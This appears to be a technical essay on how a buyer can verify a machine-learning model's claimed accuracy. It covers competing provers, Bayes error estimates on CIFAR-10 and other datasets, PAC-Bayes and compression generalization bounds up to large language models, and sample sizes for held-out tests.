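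Nobody can look up the probability of a given photograph, so a buyer of an image network must accept an absolute margin. At η = 0.001, the verifier needs at least on the order of 1,000 random photographs, but it may need to label only one.

### Whether real competitors keep each other honest

The verifier accepts labels the provers agree on without checking them, so the protocol fails if both provers report the same false labels. They might collude, or hire the same laboratory and repeat its mistakes.

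Canetti and colleagues argue informally, without proving a theorem, that payments can replace the assumption of honesty. The verifier would pay a large reward to a prover if it adopts that prover's model or if that prover exposes a contradiction in its rival's answers, and it would harshly penalize a prover caught in a contradiction. Each prover would then do best by submitting its best model and never saying anything its rival could disprove. The protocol needs some care, because a strategic prover could tell the truth about the label the verifier checks and lie about others. To catch this, the verifier can ask the losing prover to name a false label in the winner's list and run one more experiment.

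The verifier's precision also affects the provers' incentive to reduce their loss. If the verifier can't distinguish losses less than η apart, a prover whose loss is already below η has little reason to improve, since it will win at least half the time. A verifier that compares losses by their ratio still rewards a prover for reducing its loss to zero.

Canetti and colleagues cite commercial use of an older method, refereed delegation of computation, as evidence that incentives work. In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), several providers run the same training program. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step and then to one operation, which it can recompute. The total overhead is less than tenfold, compared with about 10,000-fold for the cryptographic proofs available at the time. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, also uses it in a product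 for evaluating models, according to the company's *Introducing Judge*.

If every provider is dishonest, Verde's referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's incorrect result. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre, and payments for exposing dishonesty. Verde is also only indirect evidence for refereed learning, because its disputes concern arithmetic that anyone can repeat exactly, whereas protein experiments are slower, more expensive and less certain.

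A buyer who doubts that the provers are independent can check a random sample of the labels they agree on. If 5 percent of a large batch are false, 59 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false label. For proteins, that means 59 experiments, when 54 would have been enough to compare the two models without provers.

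## Estimating the lowest possible error on CIFAR-10

A comparison with rival models can't give a lower limit on the best achievable loss, but the Bayes error can, whatever the architecture. Write p(x) for the probability that an input x has the label 1. A predictor has to give x a single label, so it is wrong with a probability of at least p(x) or 1 − p(x), whichever is smaller. The average over inputs is the Bayes error:

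R* = E[min(p(x), 1 − p(x))].

No model has a loss below R*, so R* ≤ L(H) for every hypothesis class H. If a verifier could establish that R* is at least 9 percent, it could accept a model with a loss of 10 percent as within 1 percentage point of the best model in any class.

L(H) may be far above R* for a small architecture. But a large enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function as closely as required, so it can come close to the rule that always picks the more likely label. L(H) therefore falls towards R* as the network class grows, which makes R* a natural stand-in for the lowest loss a very large network can achieve.

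### Averaging soft labels

A soft label is the probability p(x), whereas a hard label is 0 or 1. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error R* from soft labels alone. Given soft labels p₁, …, pₙ for n random inputs, the estimate is the average of min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it is within √(log(2/δ)/(8n)) of R*. About 4,600 soft labels are enough for a precision of 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. That is a quarter of what an accuracy check needs, because each term lies between 0 and 1/2 instead of 0 and 1. The number of labels needed doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

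Nobody has exact soft labels for photographs, so Ishida and colleagues used the share of people who chose each label. They took these shares from CIFAR-10H, the dataset from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains about 50 people's answers for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten classes into two in four ways and compared the estimated Bayes error with the test errors of four networks. In all four versions, the most accurate network, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error than the estimated Bayes error, which would be impossible if both figures described the same task.

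They first suspected overfitting, since the test set includes copies and near-copies of training images. The network's error rose slightly on a version of the test set without the duplicates, and much more on a fresh test set, but it stayed below the estimate.

The better explanation is that the two sets of labels come from different procedures. CIFAR-10 was made by searching the web for the name of each class, shrinking the images found, and asking people to remove the mislabelled ones. The CIFAR-10H annotators saw only the shrunken image and had to choose a class themselves. Their disagreement therefore shows how hard an image is for people to classify, not how random its CIFAR-10 label is. If 20 percent of them take a blurry bird for an aeroplane, the image contributes 0.2 to the average in a version that separates animals from vehicles. But the CIFAR-10 label may be "bird" for every image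 that looks like this one, in which case the true contribution is zero.

Ishida and colleagues scored the Vision Transformer against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers, and its error rose to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly more. The network is therefore close to optimal at predicting a random annotator's answer, which is a different task from predicting the benchmark's labels.

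### Exact Bayes errors for synthetic images

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, don't need human annotators. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns random points into images. The points for each class come from a separate Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same shape. An invertible transformation loses no information, so the generated images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussian points. For two equally common classes whose centres are D standard deviations apart, this is

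R* = 1 − Φ(D/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At a distance of two standard deviations, R* is about 16 percent. With more classes, Theisen and colleagues compute it by numerical integration, which takes too much memory for images much larger than 32 by 32 pixels.

Generated images give an auditor a setting in which the lowest possible loss, R*, is known. Theisen and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 such images at several levels of difficulty, which they set by widening the class distributions. The networks came close to R* when the classes overlapped little, but their loss was well above it when the classes overlapped more. A training method that nearly reaches the limit on one distribution may therefore miss it by a wide margin on another, so an auditor can't certify a model for the buyer's real images based on its success on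 synthetic ones.

The flow's Bayes error is also an estimate for the real dataset that the flow imitates. Theisen and colleagues compared these estimates with the lowest published errors in 2021:

| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Lowest published model error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.36% | 3.09% |
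| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of Theisen and colleagues' eleven datasets, including three in the table, a model already had a lower error than the estimated minimum. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, but the CIFAR-10 estimate is eight times the model's error. Theisen and colleagues suspect that the flow had too few training images to approximate CIFAR-10 well. They also point out that there is no obvious way to tell how far a flow's Bayes error is from the real one. A buyer who had relied on the 2.46 percent figure would have accepted a network with 2.5 percent error as close to the best possible.

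### Nearest neighbours

An older method works with hard labels. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. With unlimited examples, that neighbour is practically identical to the input, so its label is like a second random draw for the same input. Two draws differ with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that the rule's error therefore approaches D = E[2p(x)(1 − p(x))], and that

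R* ≤ D ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

They assumed that the distribution was fairly smooth, but Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result for all distributions. Solving the second inequality for R* gives a lower limit:

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2.

If D is 18 percent, for example, the Bayes error is between 10 and 18 percent. A vote among several neighbours narrows the range. *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) proves a formula that holds for all distributions. By this formula, the limiting error with 101 neighbours is at most 1.04 times R*.

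The verifier needs a lower limit, but this one holds only with unlimited examples. In a finite set of photographs, an image's nearest neighbour may show a different kind of object, and the formula counts the resulting mistakes as randomness in the labels. Suppose neighbours in a balanced two-class task are no more likely to share a label than random pairs. The nearest-neighbour rule is then wrong half the time, and the formula gives a Bayes error of 50 percent even if every label is certain.

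*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) compared nearest-neighbour estimators with two other kinds on simulated data and found the nearest-neighbour ones far more accurate. But no estimator can guarantee a given precision from a fixed number of ordinary labelled examples. To see why, suppose the inputs are N images, all equally likely. In one case, a coin flip has fixed each image's label permanently, so R* is zero. In the other, a new coin flip decides the label every time an image appears, so R* is 1/2. Only repeated images help to tell the two cases apart, as in Mutreja and Shafer's hard case. Repeats are rare below about √N examples, and N can be arbitrarily large.

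*Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) proves a stronger result about how slowly an estimate can converge. For any estimation method and any sequence of error levels that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a task distribution on which the method's expected estimation error is at or above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) describes the same obstacle for squared loss and studies estimators that assume the average label changes only gradually with the input, an assumption a buyer would have to take on trust.

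### Soft labels that make a task look hard

The verifier could ask the prover for soft labels and check their calibration, instead of estimating R* from hard labels. If the soft labels are calibrated, then 70 percent of the inputs with soft label 0.7, for example, have the label 1. The verifier can test this with fresh hard labels.

Soft labels can be perfectly calibrated and still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows this with two equally common classes that never overlap. The Bayes error is zero, but a soft label of 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated and gives an estimate of 50 percent.

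The same trick works when the labels are partly random. Suppose p(x) is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. The true Bayes error is 10 percent. A seller who reports 0.5 for every input passes the calibration check, because half of all inputs have the label 1. The claimed Bayes error is again 50 percent.

Any model with a loss below 50 percent would refute this claim, so a careful seller would fit the claim to its own model. Suppose the seller's model gives the label 1 to three quarters of group A and one quarter of group B, and 0 to all other inputs. Its loss is 30 percent. The true label is 1 for 70 percent of the inputs it labels 1 and for 30 percent of the inputs it labels 0. The seller reports these shares, 0.7 and 0.3, as soft labels. They are calibrated, and the Bayes error computed from them is 30 percent, the same as the model's loss. The model therefore looks optimal,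 although a loss of 10 percent is possible.

The general reason is that min(p, 1 − p) is a concave function of p, so its value at an average is at least the average of its values. Suppose a seller gives several inputs the same soft label s. Calibration forces s to equal the average of p(x) over those inputs, so min(s, 1 − s) is at least the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). Averaging over all soft labels gives

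E[min(s, 1 − s)] ≥ R*.

Calibrated soft labels therefore provide only an upper limit on the Bayes error. This limit is the loss of the rule that outputs 1 when s is above 1/2, so the verifier learns no more from it than from another model's accuracy. Merging inputs does not raise the limit if p(x) is on the same side of 1/2 for all of them. For example, replacing 0.6 and 0.9 by 0.75 leaves the average error at 0.25.

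Honest soft labels can also be coarse. Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error of acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from reviewers' average scores, which they calibrate against the final decisions. Their estimates range from 6.8 percent for 2017 to 9.6 percent for 2022. Two papers with the same average score may have very different chances of acceptance given the text of their reviews, so a predictor that uses that text could have a lower error.

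Ushio and colleagues show that one method, isotonic calibration, does work if the soft labels rank the inputs correctly. It sorts inputs by soft label and then finds the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the hard labels. If the inputs are in the true order of p(x), the estimate approaches R*, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/3). In simulations, the estimate remained accurate when up to about 2.5 percent of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10H, where the unadjusted estimate is far too high, isotonic calibration gave a much more plausible one. It can correct soft labels from annotators who are too unsure about every image but still recognize which images are the most ambiguous. The method doesn't help when a seller merges inputs, and a buyer who doesn't know p(x) can't check the ranking.

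A common test of Bayes error estimators would not expose the seller either. FeeBee, which Ushio and colleagues use to compare calibration methods, replaces a share ρ of the labels with random ones, which changes the Bayes error from R* to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)R*. Since R* is unknown, FeeBee penalizes an estimate only if it falls below ρ/2 or above ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)E, where E is the error of some existing model. If that model is the seller's, an estimator that assumes it is optimal will always report the upper end of this range and get a perfect score.

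### Labelling each input more than once

Repeated labelling can give a lower limit on R*, which calibration can't. If each input has m independent labels drawn from the true label distribution, the share of 1s among them can serve as a soft label. Ushio and colleagues prove that the expected estimate is then never above R*. The reason is again concavity, but here it matters because the shares scatter around p(x), not because different values of p(x) are merged. With one label per input, the estimate is always zero. In the example with groups A and B, where the true value is 10 percent, the estimate averages 9 percent with two labels per input and, by Ushio and colleagues' bound, at least 9.77 percent with 50.

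Two labels per input also allow a sharper calculation. The rate at which they disagree is D in Cover and Hart's inequality, which the verifier can now measure without finding similar inputs. In the example, D is 18 percent, so R* is at least 10 percent, and here it is exactly 10 percent. The seller's soft labels of 0.7 and 0.3 imply a disagreement rate of 42 percent, so about 50 inputs labelled twice would usually be enough to show that they are wrong.

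By Hoeffding's inequality, the verifier can measure D to within 1 point, with 95 percent confidence, by labelling 18,444 inputs twice. If the measured D is 18 percent, R* is at least 9.4 percent, so a model with a loss of 12 percent is within 2.6 points of the best member of any class, however large. The number of inputs doesn't depend on the VC dimension d. Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε² examples doesn't apply here because it assumes that the verifier gets only one label with each random input. If the labels are almost as random as coin flips, a small error in D has a large effect on the lower bound for R*, and the number of inputs rises to the order of 1/ε⁴, but it still doesn't depend on the network.

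Ishida and colleagues have already made nearly this measurement for a real network. They collected several people's labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST and divided the images into two classes, one for tops and dresses and one for everything else. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48 percent. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had an error of 3.85 percent against labels drawn from the same annotators. Because the estimate tends to be too low, the network is within about 0.4 points of the best possible predictor of an annotator's answer, apart from sampling error. It is therefore at least that close to the best network with its own architecture.

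The extra labels have to come from the process that defines the task. If the contract measures loss against a typical annotator's answer, the verifier can hire more annotators. If the task is to predict whether a patient will fall ill within a year, the outcome occurs only once, so the verifier can't get a second label. CIFAR-10 has a similar problem, because its labels come from the original photographs and new annotators see only the shrunken versions.

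Annotators who share misconceptions disagree less often than independent ones. This lowers the limit, but the limit is still valid. Annotators who are less reliable than the task's own labels disagree too often, which can push the limit above the true Bayes error. A dishonest prover could cause this by adding random mistakes, so the verifier has to collect both labels itself.

Honest labelling mistakes are less harmful if they are random and affect the model's test labels in the same way. If each label is wrong with probability ν, independently of everything else, the model's loss changes from L to ν + (1 − 2ν)L and the Bayes error changes from R* to ν + (1 − 2ν)R*. The gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2ν, so it shrinks by only 4 percent when one label in 50 is wrong. Mistakes can matter much more in a fixed test set with one label per image. On the version of CIFAR-10 that separates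 animals from vehicles, the Vision Transformer's error is 0.05 percent, or five images out of 10,000, so five wrong labels could account for all of it.

At that level of accuracy, the verifier can check accuracy alone, without knowing the Bayes error. A small network with 10 percent error on the ten-class task is harder to verify. Another model's error of 0.3 percent shows that the Bayes error is at most about 0.3 percent, so even knowing it exactly would leave a gap of at least about 9.7 points. That gap might be due to poor training or to the small architecture, and relabelling the images can't show which.

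## Generalization bounds as certificates, from MNIST to language models

A seller can prove an upper limit on a network's loss even when nobody can tell how far the network is from the best in its class. The proof can use the same examples the network was trained on. The error rate on those examples, called the training error, doesn't limit the loss by itself, because a network can memorize them. A generalization bound therefore adds a penalty to the training error that grows with the complexity of the model. The most convenient measure of complexity for a verifier is the length of a file that describes the model.

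### A penalty for every bit

Before the verifier draws any data, it agrees with the prover on a description language, such as a decompression program that turns strings of bits into networks. No valid description may be the beginning of another one. The verifier then draws m independent labelled examples and gives them to the prover. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that the language can describe satisfies

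loss ≤ training error + √((bits·ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)),

where "bits" is the length of that network's description.

The proof starts with a single network, chosen before the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its error rate on the m examples falls more than t below its true loss is at most e^(−2mt²). Each network with a description of b bits then gets a share δ/2^b of the permitted failure probability δ. Setting e^(−2mt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives the square root above. Because no description is the beginning of another, the shares add up to at most δ, so the probability that the inequality fails for at least one network is also at most δ.

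This is why the bound is sound against a dishonest prover. The prover can choose its network by any method, including memorizing the examples, because the inequality covers every network it could choose. The verifier decompresses the file, counts its bits and measures the network's error rate on the m examples. The verifier must draw those examples itself, independently and from the task distribution, because a prover that supplied them could leave out every example its network gets wrong.

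The penalty is large even for tiny networks. For a network described in 10,000 bits, it is 26 percentage points with 50,000 examples and 95 percent confidence. If the verifier instead tests the finished network on 10,000 held-out examples that the prover has never seen, the penalty is 1.2 points at the same confidence, regardless of the description's length. Reducing the penalty to 1.2 points using the 10,000-bit description would take about 23 million examples.

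Ordinary networks are far bigger than 10,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, the penalty reaches 100 points at about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, while a network with 10 million 32-bit weights takes up 40 megabytes. Learning theorists call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the loss of random guessing. Until 2017, every bound computed for a network with many more weights than training examples was vacuous.

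### PAC-Bayes and the first useful numbers

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomized models. The two parties first fix a probability distribution P over networks, called the prior. After training, the prover delivers another distribution Q, called the posterior, and the model draws fresh weights from Q for every input. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give McAllester's 1999 bound in this form, which holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

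average loss ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ) + 2)/(2m − 1)).

Both averages are over networks drawn from Q. If Q contains only one network and P gives it probability 1/2^bits, the divergence is bits·ln 2, and the formula reduces to the compression bound apart from small terms. Randomizing helps because many weights can change a little without affecting the predictions, so the prover can specify those weights roughly, which takes fewer bits.

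Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used this to get the first informative bounds for networks with far more weights than examples. They first trained a network in the usual way on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself, adjusting both the weights and the amount of noise on each one. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights instead of on zero, which made the divergence smaller.

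For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, which is one bit for every 64 weights. The bound was 16.1 percent, while the randomized network's error on test images was about 3.4 percent. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the bound that is tighter when errors are rare; the square-root formula would give about 24 percent. The bound rose to as much as 22.3 percent for larger networks, although their test errors were about the same.

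They also trained a network on random labels. It got fewer than 1 percent of the training labels and about half of the test labels wrong. The bound on its error rate was above 100 percent, so the certificate correctly gave no assurance about a network that had only memorized its data.

### From digits to photographs

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, derived bounds using compression methods that engineers already used to fit networks onto phones. They removed most of the weights of a small network for MNIST, rounded the rest to a few shared values and added noise. This reduced its effective size to 6.23 kilobytes and gave an error bound of 46 percent on the full ten-digit task, where ordinary networks have an error of about 1 percent. For ImageNet, they compressed a network designed for mobile devices to an effective 350 kilobytes.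 The bound was 96.5 percent, compared with an error of about 40 percent for the pruned network on validation images and 99.9 percent for random guessing among the 1,000 classes.

Zhou and colleagues estimated that compressing a network to 30 kilobytes, with 10 percent training error and 30 percent test error, would give a sharp bound. The formula above gives a bound of about 36 percent for that case. In the experiments discussed here, nobody has compressed an accurate ImageNet network that far.

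In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) obtained much tighter bounds by also training the prior. The bound remains valid as long as the examples used to train the prior are separate from those used to compute the bound. On MNIST, a prior centred on random weights gave a bound of 21.7 percent for a network with 5.1 percent test error. When they trained the prior on half of the images and computed the bound from the other half, the bound fell to 1.55 percent and the test error to 1.04 percent. On CIFAR-10, they trained the prior on 35,000 images and computed the bound from the remaining 15,000. The bound was 16.7 percent and the test error 14.8 percent.

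These bounds are close to the true errors mainly because of the data split. The MNIST prior already had a test error of 1.04 percent, and the CIFAR-10 prior 14.9 percent, so the second stage of training changed almost nothing. The certificate was therefore close to an ordinary test of a finished network on unseen examples. Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 that when the divergence is near zero, the PAC-Bayes bound is a variant of Hoeffding's bound on a held-out set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for CIFAR-10, and adds that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks are still much weaker than estimates from a separate test set.

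To see how much compression could prove by itself, Lotfi and colleagues restricted training to a small random subspace. On CIFAR-10, only 3,500 numbers determined how all the weights differed from their random starting values, and each of those numbers could take one of seven values. The description needed to record only these choices and a few settings, since a random seed reproduces everything else. They also computed bounds with trained priors, all at 95 percent confidence:

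| Dataset | Bound, prior independent of all training data | Bound, prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The CIFAR-10 network in the middle column takes up 1.2 kilobytes, about the same as the 10,000 bits in the earlier example, so about 26 of its 58 points are the penalty and the other 32 or so must be training error. Compressing a network reduces the penalty but also makes the network less accurate. The best bound comes from balancing the two, so an honest seller who wants a good certificate may have to deliver a less accurate model.

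Training can start from a public network trained on other data instead of from random weights, and then the description has to cover only the changes. When Lotfi and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, the CIFAR-10 bound fell from 58.2 to 35.1 percent.

### Language models: from documents to tokens

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is usually the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next, measured in bits. Guessing at random among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first informative bounds, for versions of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. It treated each document as one example. There are far fewer documents than tokens, so the bounds were informative only for models trained in a heavily compressed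 form, and those models wrote ungrammatical text. Merely rounding the weights of an ordinary GPT-2 gave a vacuous bound.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example. Because tokens in a document depend on each other, it replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which only compares each token with what could have come next after the same preceding text. This made it possible to certify LLaMA2 models, which people use in practice, after rounding their weights to 2 bits each. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound for the 7-billion-weight model was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The model's most likely token is wrong at most 47.5 percent of the time.

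The 70-billion-weight model fits the text better, but its bounds are worse, at 6.39 bits and 58.3 percent, because the compression formula penalizes its size. At 2 bits per weight, the formula adds about 6 points to the error bound for the smaller model and 20 for the larger one. Subtracting these penalties from the bounds leaves training errors of roughly 41 and 38 percent. A buyer who relied on the certificates would therefore choose the less accurate model.

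These bounds also cover less than a buyer would want. They limit the average loss if someone redrew each next token while keeping the preceding text in the dataset unchanged, but not the loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the bounded quantity is still informative because the next token is often hard to predict even in a familiar context. In their experiments with GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of this quantity had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

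### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reduces the main part of the penalty by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The paper measures loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and defines a complexity C as roughly the number of compressed bits per training token, multiplied by ln 2. The earlier token-level penalty grows with √C, but the largest term in the new one grows with C, which is smaller than √C when C is below 1.

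Their illustration assumes 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. C is then about 1/9, and the total penalty is about 1.8 nats. Added to a training loss of about 2 nats, this gives a guaranteed loss of at most about 3.8 nats. That is equivalent to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for the training loss. Random guessing has a loss of about 11 nats. Finzi and colleagues computed such bounds for the Pythia models, which have public training data, after rounding their weights to 4 bits. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it did not compress properly. For the others, the bound improved with model size, since larger models' losses varied less and rounding reduced their accuracy less.

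However, the guarantee covers a modified model. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit because a model can give almost no probability to the correct next token, and a few such mistakes could make the average loss very large. Finzi and colleagues therefore mix the rounded model's predictions with uniform random guesses. In their illustration, the guesses get a weight of about 10 percent, so text from the certified model would contain a random token roughly every ten tokens, too many for a commercial product. Limits on the share of wrong tokens, like the 47.5 percent for LLaMA2, don't need the mixing because that loss can't exceed 1. The bounds of Finzi and colleagues, like the 2024 bounds, cover only the next token after text in the training data, not the quality of whole answers.

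*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the number of weights with the number of features active in a model's internal representations. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound is 14.84 bits for GPT-2 small, just below the 15.62 bits of random guessing, and 13.60 bits for Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for random guessing. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound is vacuous. The 2024 token-level bound for GPT-2 small was much tighter, at 7.61 bits, but it used a dataset of 9 billion tokens.

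Researchers have also moved beyond next-token prediction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the loss of a fixed model with an optimized prompt. Compression works well here because only the prompt has to be described. A 50-token prompt takes about 780 bits if all 50,000 tokens are equally likely, so the penalty is 7 points with 50,000 examples but 52 points with 1,000. The paper therefore looks for priors that give promising prompts a higher probability.

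### What the verifier has to check

The prover must not choose the description language or the prior after seeing the data. Suppose the prover's network has memorized the 50,000 examples, and the prover proposes a language in which the one-bit string "0" stands for that network. The formula would then certify a loss of at most 0.6 percent, even if the network guesses at random on new inputs. The verifier can prevent this by fixing the decompression program before drawing the examples. If the prior is a trained network, the prover has to commit to that network's weights before the verifier draws the examples.

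The same rule applies to public starting points. A model trained on web pages may have been trained on the verifier's examples, in which case the prior isn't independent of them. A prover can still try many training settings and keep the best result, provided the certificate includes the bits needed to specify the choice. Choosing among 42 million settings adds only about 25 bits.

The verifier should next check that the certified model is the one the buyer will use. For a compression bound, the verifier should decompress the file itself and run the result. If the seller delivers the original weights at full precision, the certificate does not directly cover them. The verifier can extend it to them by measuring how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled inputs, as with rival models, and adding that rate to the certified limit. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) develops bounds based on certifiable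 surrogates, models that stand in for the one of interest.

With PAC-Bayes, the buyer has to use the randomized model, drawing fresh weights from Q for each prediction. A seller who delivers a single network from Q could choose an unusually bad one, since the bound limits only the average loss over Q. Most buyers would prefer a fixed network, and it is often more accurate. In one of the MNIST experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the randomized network had an error of 5.1 percent and the network at the centre of the distribution had an error of 2.6 percent, but the certificate didn't cover the central network. For two-class tasks, a majority vote over Q is a certified alternative. Whenever the vote is wrong, networks with at least half of Q's probability are wrong, so the vote's loss is at most twice the average loss.

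Finally, the examples must be drawn independently from the buyer's own task distribution. Fifty thousand scans from 500 patients don't count as 50,000 independent examples, because scans of the same patient resemble each other. For a language model, the buyer would need an enormous amount of its own text. With a million tokens, the penalty for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 model would be about 7,000 percentage points. Testing the finished model on the same million tokens would bring a penalty of about 0.12 points, if the prover hadn't seen them before.

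### When a certificate beats a held-out test

The argument for generalization bounds is that the whole dataset can help train the model, and part of it can also certify the result. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call this self-certified learning. They also used the certificates to choose training settings, which normally requires a separate validation set. When they trained more than 600 networks on a tenth of MNIST, those with lower bounds tended to have lower test errors.

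For a description of 10,000 bits, however, the saving is tiny. The penalty of 26 points on 50,000 examples equals that of a held-out test on 22 examples, so the seller could train on the other 49,978 and lose almost nothing. Even for the 50-token prompt, a test on about 275 held-out examples gives the same penalty as the bound.

The certificate is more useful when the description is only a few bits long. If the prover has committed to 1,000 candidate models and uses the verifier's 50,000 examples to pick the best one, identifying that model takes about 10 bits and the penalty is 1 point. A held-out test would need about 15,000 of those examples to match it. A certificate can also be the only option if the prover has already seen every example the verifier owns and new ones are too expensive to collect. If the verifier can get 10,000 new examples, a certificate adds little, because a valid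 upper limit can't be lower than the true loss and the held-out limit is usually only a point or two above that loss.

Either way, the buyer learns only about the left side of the inequality, L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. The CIFAR-10 certificate of 16.7 percent would be equally valid whether the best network with the same architecture had a loss of 1 percent or 14 percent. Hoeffding's inequality also bounds loss from below, so with a slightly larger penalty, no describable network has a loss much below its own training error. But turning this into a lower limit on the best achievable loss would again require proof that no other network fits the examples much better.

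## Checking a claimed accuracy with the verifier's own samples

A buyer who can collect fresh labelled examples doesn't need a generalization bound, because it can measure the delivered model's loss directly.

1. The seller hands over the model, or publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, and can't change it afterwards.
2. The buyer draws n new labelled examples from the task distribution.
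3. The buyer runs the model on them and counts k errors.
4. The buyer computes an interval around k/n and rejects the seller's claim if the claimed loss lies below the interval.

### How many examples the test takes

Once the model is fixed, each new example is like the toss of a biased coin that shows an error with probability L(h). The two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured rate can stray:

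Prob[ |k/n − L(h)| > t ] ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

For a margin of 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence, t is 0.01 and the right side must be 0.05. Solving for n gives ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), which is the earlier figure of 18,444 examples. Halving the margin quadruples this to about 74,000. Keeping the 1-point margin and raising the confidence to 99.9 percent takes only about 38,000.

The formula has no term for the network, so the verifier needs the same number of examples for a network with a thousand weights as for one with a trillion. A larger network only increases the compute needed to run each example.

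Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a model that is wrong half the time. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the actual distribution of the error count, which is narrower when errors are rare. These are the approximate numbers of examples that put both ends of the interval within 1 point of the measured rate:

| Method and measured error rate | Examples for ±1 point at 95 percent |
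|---|---|
| Hoeffding, any rate | 18,444 |
| Exact binomial, 50 percent | 9,700 |
| Exact binomial, 20 percent | 6,400 |
| Exact binomial, 10 percent | 3,800 |
| Exact binomial, 1 percent | 750 |

The buyer can use the seller's claimed rate to plan the sample size. If the model is much worse than claimed, the interval will be wider than planned, but the measured rate will already refute the claim.

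At very low error rates, the buyer can demand a perfect score on a short test. A model with a loss above 1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of getting all 300 examples right. But a model with a loss of 0.5 percent, which meets the contract's 1 percent limit, passes only 22 percent of the time, so the test suits a seller whose model makes almost no errors.

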